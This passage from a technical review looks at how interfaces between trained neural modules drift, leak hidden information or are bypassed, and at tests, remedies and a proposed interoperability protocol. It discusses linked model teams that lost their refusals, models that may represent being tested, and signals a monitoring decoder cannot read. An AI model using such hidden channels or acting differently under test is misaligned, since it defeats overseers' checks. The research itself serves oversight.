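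A bypass develops when a later module can get the information another way and that way is easier to learn. The flexible count module received the visual features of every box, so it learned to recognise objects itself. Designers had built that route, and an engineer could have found it before training by listing the module's inputs. Some bypasses do not appear in any diagram, such as when the reader model did not use its retrieved passage and answered from facts in its own parameters.

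In the linked teams, the system as a whole changed even though every language model stayed the same. Engineers may have shown that a frozen model behaves well on every message in some set. Training a link to that model doesn't make the finding false, but it can make the finding useless because the link now sends messages outside the set, as happened in the linked teams, where the set contained only text.

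These failures can occur together. In the llama example, the find module missed every llama, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Its output no longer meant "llamas" and also reflected a condition that a later module was supposed to apply.

A remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing about another. Narrowing the interface limits extra information, since an interface with K possible messages can carry at most log₂ K bits:

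I(x; z) ≤ log₂ K

There are K! ways to assign K meanings to K messages one-to-one. A network with ten digit names can pass on at most 3.3 bits per image, but it can assign those names in 3,628,800 ways. In the benchmark of even and odd pairs, the training sums rule out all but two of these assignments, and one of the two misreads every digit.

Labelling the concepts has the opposite weakness. It fixes what each value means, but 0.01 and 0.02 can both correctly mean "absent" while the difference between them carries a second bit. Neither remedy stops information from taking another route. The energy-based concept model, for example, had almost no measurable leakage through its concepts because it took its information directly from the image.

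### What each test detects

Adding noise to an image or paraphrasing a text can expose a code that depends on fine detail. The change has to destroy the code but preserve the intended meaning, so researchers need some idea of where the code is. Smooth noise barely affected CycleGAN's signal, so if Chu and colleagues had tested only smooth noise, they would have concluded that the map contained no hidden signal.

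Two tests of this kind can also disagree. Bashkirova and colleagues rounded the colours of generated maps to the official palette, and separately added noise of increasing strength. On aerial photographs, their additional discriminator reduced the damage from rounding by two thirds but reduced the sensitivity to noise by only 6%. The noise measure covers strengths up to about 25 brightness steps. Noise that strong may damage the visible map as well as a hidden signal, which would mask an improvement.

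The rounding test can give false reassurance too. It measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes, so a system whose reconstructions are already poor can score well. UNIT, another translator trained with a cycle loss, may be an example. On the game frames it scored 6.4, far better than CycleGAN's 27.4, but its labelling accuracy was only 7.5%, compared with 22.6% for CycleGAN. It was also still about four fifths as sensitive to noise as CycleGAN.

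Paraphrasing a statement cannot reveal that it is false. Denamganaï found that descriptions mostly survived paraphrasing but did barely better than versions with one false claim, and explains the contrast by treating training and oversight as different games. During training, the reconstructor rebuilds one activation from one description, without comparing rival descriptions. A person checking a model has to decide which of several plausible descriptions is true. Denamganaï suggests adding a loss that compares true descriptions with false ones.

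Scoring the interface against a reference, such as a human translation or boxes drawn by experts, is the most direct test for changed meaning, and it can show which module is at fault. But it can miss extra information. One concept model predicted every concept correctly and still depended heavily on the exact values it gave them. A correct message may also go unused, as when image agents cropped the right object but gave the same answer after researchers masked the crop.

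A single reference also covers only one kind of content. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several scores over 12 training runs. The descriptions improved for most of training at revealing a secret word and naming concepts the researchers had injected, but they revealed less about mathematical methods and the period of a text. Anyone who measured only the secret word would have concluded that longer training was better. A low score may mean that the activation lacks the information, that the information is of little use for rebuilding the activation, or that the verbalizer has not yet learned to report it.

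When no reference exists, which is often the case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Among claims they could check against the text, recurring ones were more likely to be true. But a systematic error would also recur, so repetition is only a rough guide.

Interventions test whether the receiver uses a message as its meaning implies, and they can expose a bypass. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Researchers then suppressed an internal feature they had labelled "Texas" and activated one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the labels had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer.

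They are less convinced by the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of Claude Opus 4.6's internal state. The vector built from this edit shifted the answers more effectively than a random vector did, but it also carries the edit's content, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The experiment supports a causal link between the state and the answer, but it does not establish that the state was a belief about rewards, as the description implied.

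The same problem affects claims that a model knows it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared safety tests with real use, strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic. How often the descriptions mentioned testing generally changed as predicted. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing that a prompt looks artificial would respond to these changes in the same way. Interventions like these can rule out many wrong explanations but still leave several that predict the same results.

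Replacing a module with a separately trained one can expose a private code, because the new module has had no chance to learn it. In Dingeto's small story models, a separate reconstructor made little use of the false words the original had relied on. The test is much weaker if the modules are closely related. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a verbalizer and reconstructor trained for one model still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in reconstruction. This doesn't show that an unrelated module or a person would understand the messages. Separately trained modules can also make the same mistake, as when several networks learn the same reasoning shortcut.

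These tests might not have revealed the loss of refusals in the linked teams. Researchers found it by giving the complete teams harmful requests, which the links' training data did not include.

### What each remedy costs

The cost of protecting a boundary depends partly on whether the intended message contains enough information for the task. Let c be the intended meaning of the message for input x, and y the right answer. With a cross-entropy loss, the best possible receiver of c alone has a loss of H(y | c), and the best system with full access to the input has a loss of H(y | x). Since x determines c, the difference is

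H(y | c) − H(y | x) = I(y; x | c)

This is the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the intended message. In the two-bit example it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is exactly how much the leak reduced the loss. If it is zero, protecting the boundary need not increase the loss. In practice, though, a receiver may be too weak to use an adequate message, and training may not find the best system with or without the boundary.

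| Remedy | Performance fell | Performance held or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing one module | Bird species: 24.3% wrong instead of 19.9% | Knee grades: error of 0.418 either way |
| Limiting capacity | Object shapes, with rounded concepts: 24.2% right instead of 99.9% | Cell nuclei, with a low-pass filter: F1 of 74.0 instead of 68.6 |
| Supervising the interface | Translation, with a large weight on human examples: German score of 24.6 instead of 27.1 | Text module network: answer F1 of 65.7 instead of 65.3 |
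| Penalising departure from a starting point or assigned role | Question splitting: 86% of the gain in accuracy lost | Translation, with a fluency term: German score of 27.7 instead of 24.5 |
| Training for correct response to interventions | No clear measurement | Household tasks: 70.5% success instead of 58.8% |

Freezing the sender preserves the meaning of its messages, but the receiver can still learn to use information that leaks by accident. Freezing the receiver instead prevents the two modules from developing a new code together, though the sender may learn to exploit the receiver's quirks. In the linked teams, the boundaries eroded even when every language model was frozen.

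Limits on capacity hurt performance when the task needs information that the intended message leaves out, as with the object shapes, but they can help when the message is sufficient. In Bashkirova and colleagues' task of replacing one actor with another, a translation with no hidden information could contain everything needed to translate back, and adding noise during training reduced the translation error by about a third, from 32.5 to 22.2. With aerial photographs, where maps leave out much of the content, labelling accuracy rose only from 23.3% to 24.2%.

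To supervise the interface, someone must decide what counts as a good message, and truth alone is not enough. Denamganaï points out that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. He measures how informative a statement is by −log μ, where μ is the share of activations for which it is true. With logarithms to base 2, a statement true of one activation in a thousand carries about 10 bits, while "the model is processing text" carries none. The gap between truth and informativeness may explain why Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer became vague when they rewarded true claims throughout training. Vague claims are more likely to be true, and the reward for reconstruction was evidently too weak to offset that advantage.

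The false descriptions of internal states suggest that a penalty for leaving the starting point is only as good as that point. The form of the penalty also matters. When Lee and colleagues rewarded fluency word by word instead of once per sentence, results got worse. They suspect that training favored the frequent fluency rewards over the single reward for the German translation.

Training for interventions acts directly on the receiver. It made the receiver in the household tasks use its messages, and it kept corrections effective in bird models with a side route. But it covers only the changes that developers make during training, so training with true concept values may not prepare a model for a deliberately false one.

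### Neural Interoperability Protocols

All these remedies are meant to protect a particular pair or team of modules. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, instead proposes a public specification that developers agree on before they train any of the modules. It defines the format of the messages, called packets, what they must mean, what a receiver must be able to do with them, and the point in the computation where one module hands over to the next. Developers who follow it can choose their own networks and training methods.

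In the main experiments, each model has a first part that produces a packet and a second part that continues from it. The two parts train together on

task loss + λ · anchor loss

The anchor loss penalises packets that a fixed public decoder cannot decode into the specified meaning. This resembles the joint training of a concept bottleneck. Bagheri then inserts a packet from one model, without an adapter or further training, into another model that was trained separately.

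One experiment used eight small networks that had to find the value belonging to a given key. Four trained only on the task, and four also trained to give their packets a shared meaning. All eight solved their own task perfectly. When Bagheri exchanged packets within each group, the models with the shared meaning still answered 100% of new problems correctly, while the others answered 35.65%. Each task-only model could perform perfectly with its own code, as the relabelling argument predicts. With only four models in each group, the 95% interval for the 64-point difference is wide, from 28 to 100 points. The shared-meaning group also received extra supervision, and the comparison does not show that training for a shared meaning is the best way to use that supervision.

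Another comparison shows that a narrow interface doesn't create a shared meaning by itself. Bagheri measured how well a model performs with another model's packet by

(p_swapped − p_corrupted) / (p_own − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability the receiver gives to the right answer: with the other model's packet, after a corrupted input, and with its own packet. A score of 0 means no improvement over the corrupted input, and 1 means full recovery. With the anchor loss, packets made from correct inputs scored 0.968 higher than packets made from corrupted ones. Without it, the difference was −0.006, although the packets still consisted of only four numbers. When Bagheri kept the anchor loss but mixed the four numbers by a fixed public rule, the difference was 0.993. The modules needed an agreed code, but not one with a separate number for each meaning.

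Bagheri also checked that receivers can do further work with a packet, not just read off a finished answer. In this task, the sender gets s and r₁ and the receiver later gets r₂. All are numbers from 0 to 3, and the models compute

m = (s + r₁) mod 4, then y = (m + r₂) mod 4

The sender produces the packet before r₂ is available, so it cannot know y. Even so, packets from other models achieved 0.838 of full recovery, compared with 0.049 for corrupted packets.

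Models shared meanings only for what the specification named. In one task, each input had four properties, each with four possible values, and a later question could ask about any of them. When the specification covered three properties, models reading another model's packet answered 95.3% of questions about those three correctly, but only 25.6% about the fourth, which is about the same as guessing. Each model's packets still contained the fourth property, but every model encoded it differently. A developer therefore has to know in advance which meanings will matter, as with a list of concepts.

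The protocol also worked across two types of image network, ResNets and ConvNeXts. The ten ConvNeXts were trained after Bagheri had fixed the specification, without access to the internal states of the first ten models. In both directions, the average result was within the preset margin of 0.03 from a calculated reference. However, Bagheri had revised the evaluation plan after examining an exploratory pair, and earlier research had used some of the test images.

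Two modules can meet that standard without being equally good replacements. In a separate group of eight image networks, giving ConvNeXts packets from ResNets instead of their own lowered a recovery score from 0.48 to 0.36. Giving ResNets packets from ConvNeXts raised the score from 0.39 to 0.47. An engineer who swaps modules would therefore have to measure the effect on each receiver.

The largest gap for safety is extra information. If the public decoder multiplies a packet z by a matrix D, it cannot detect any addition n for which Dn = 0, because

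D(z + n) = Dz

In a task where packets stored four facts, Bagheri replaced the part invisible to the public decoder with random values of the same size. The decoded meaning hardly changed, but the receiver's squared error rose from 0.0085 to 0.0266, so receivers were sensitive to something the decoder could not read. This is not evidence of a hidden code, because the random values may have been unlike anything in training. Swapping the invisible parts of natural packets that stored the same fact had no detectable effect, but a swap would also preserve any hidden copy of that fact. Bagheri did not test packets that leak information.

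Other methods can also connect models. An adapter fitted to each pair afterwards scored 0.966, almost the same as the protocol's 0.968, but developers need access to the existing models' internal states and a new adapter for every pair. Bagheri accepts that an ordinary software interface may be simpler and easier to check for messages that people can specify completely in symbols.

The experiments do not show that independent companies could use a protocol successfully, because they used small artificial tasks and standard image collections, and the models followed a coordinated training recipe. They tested exchanges between models with frozen parameters. If developers later fine-tuned two compatible modules together on the task loss alone, the specification would not prevent the packets' meaning from changing. Developers would have to keep the anchor loss during that training or repeat the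 exchange tests afterwards.
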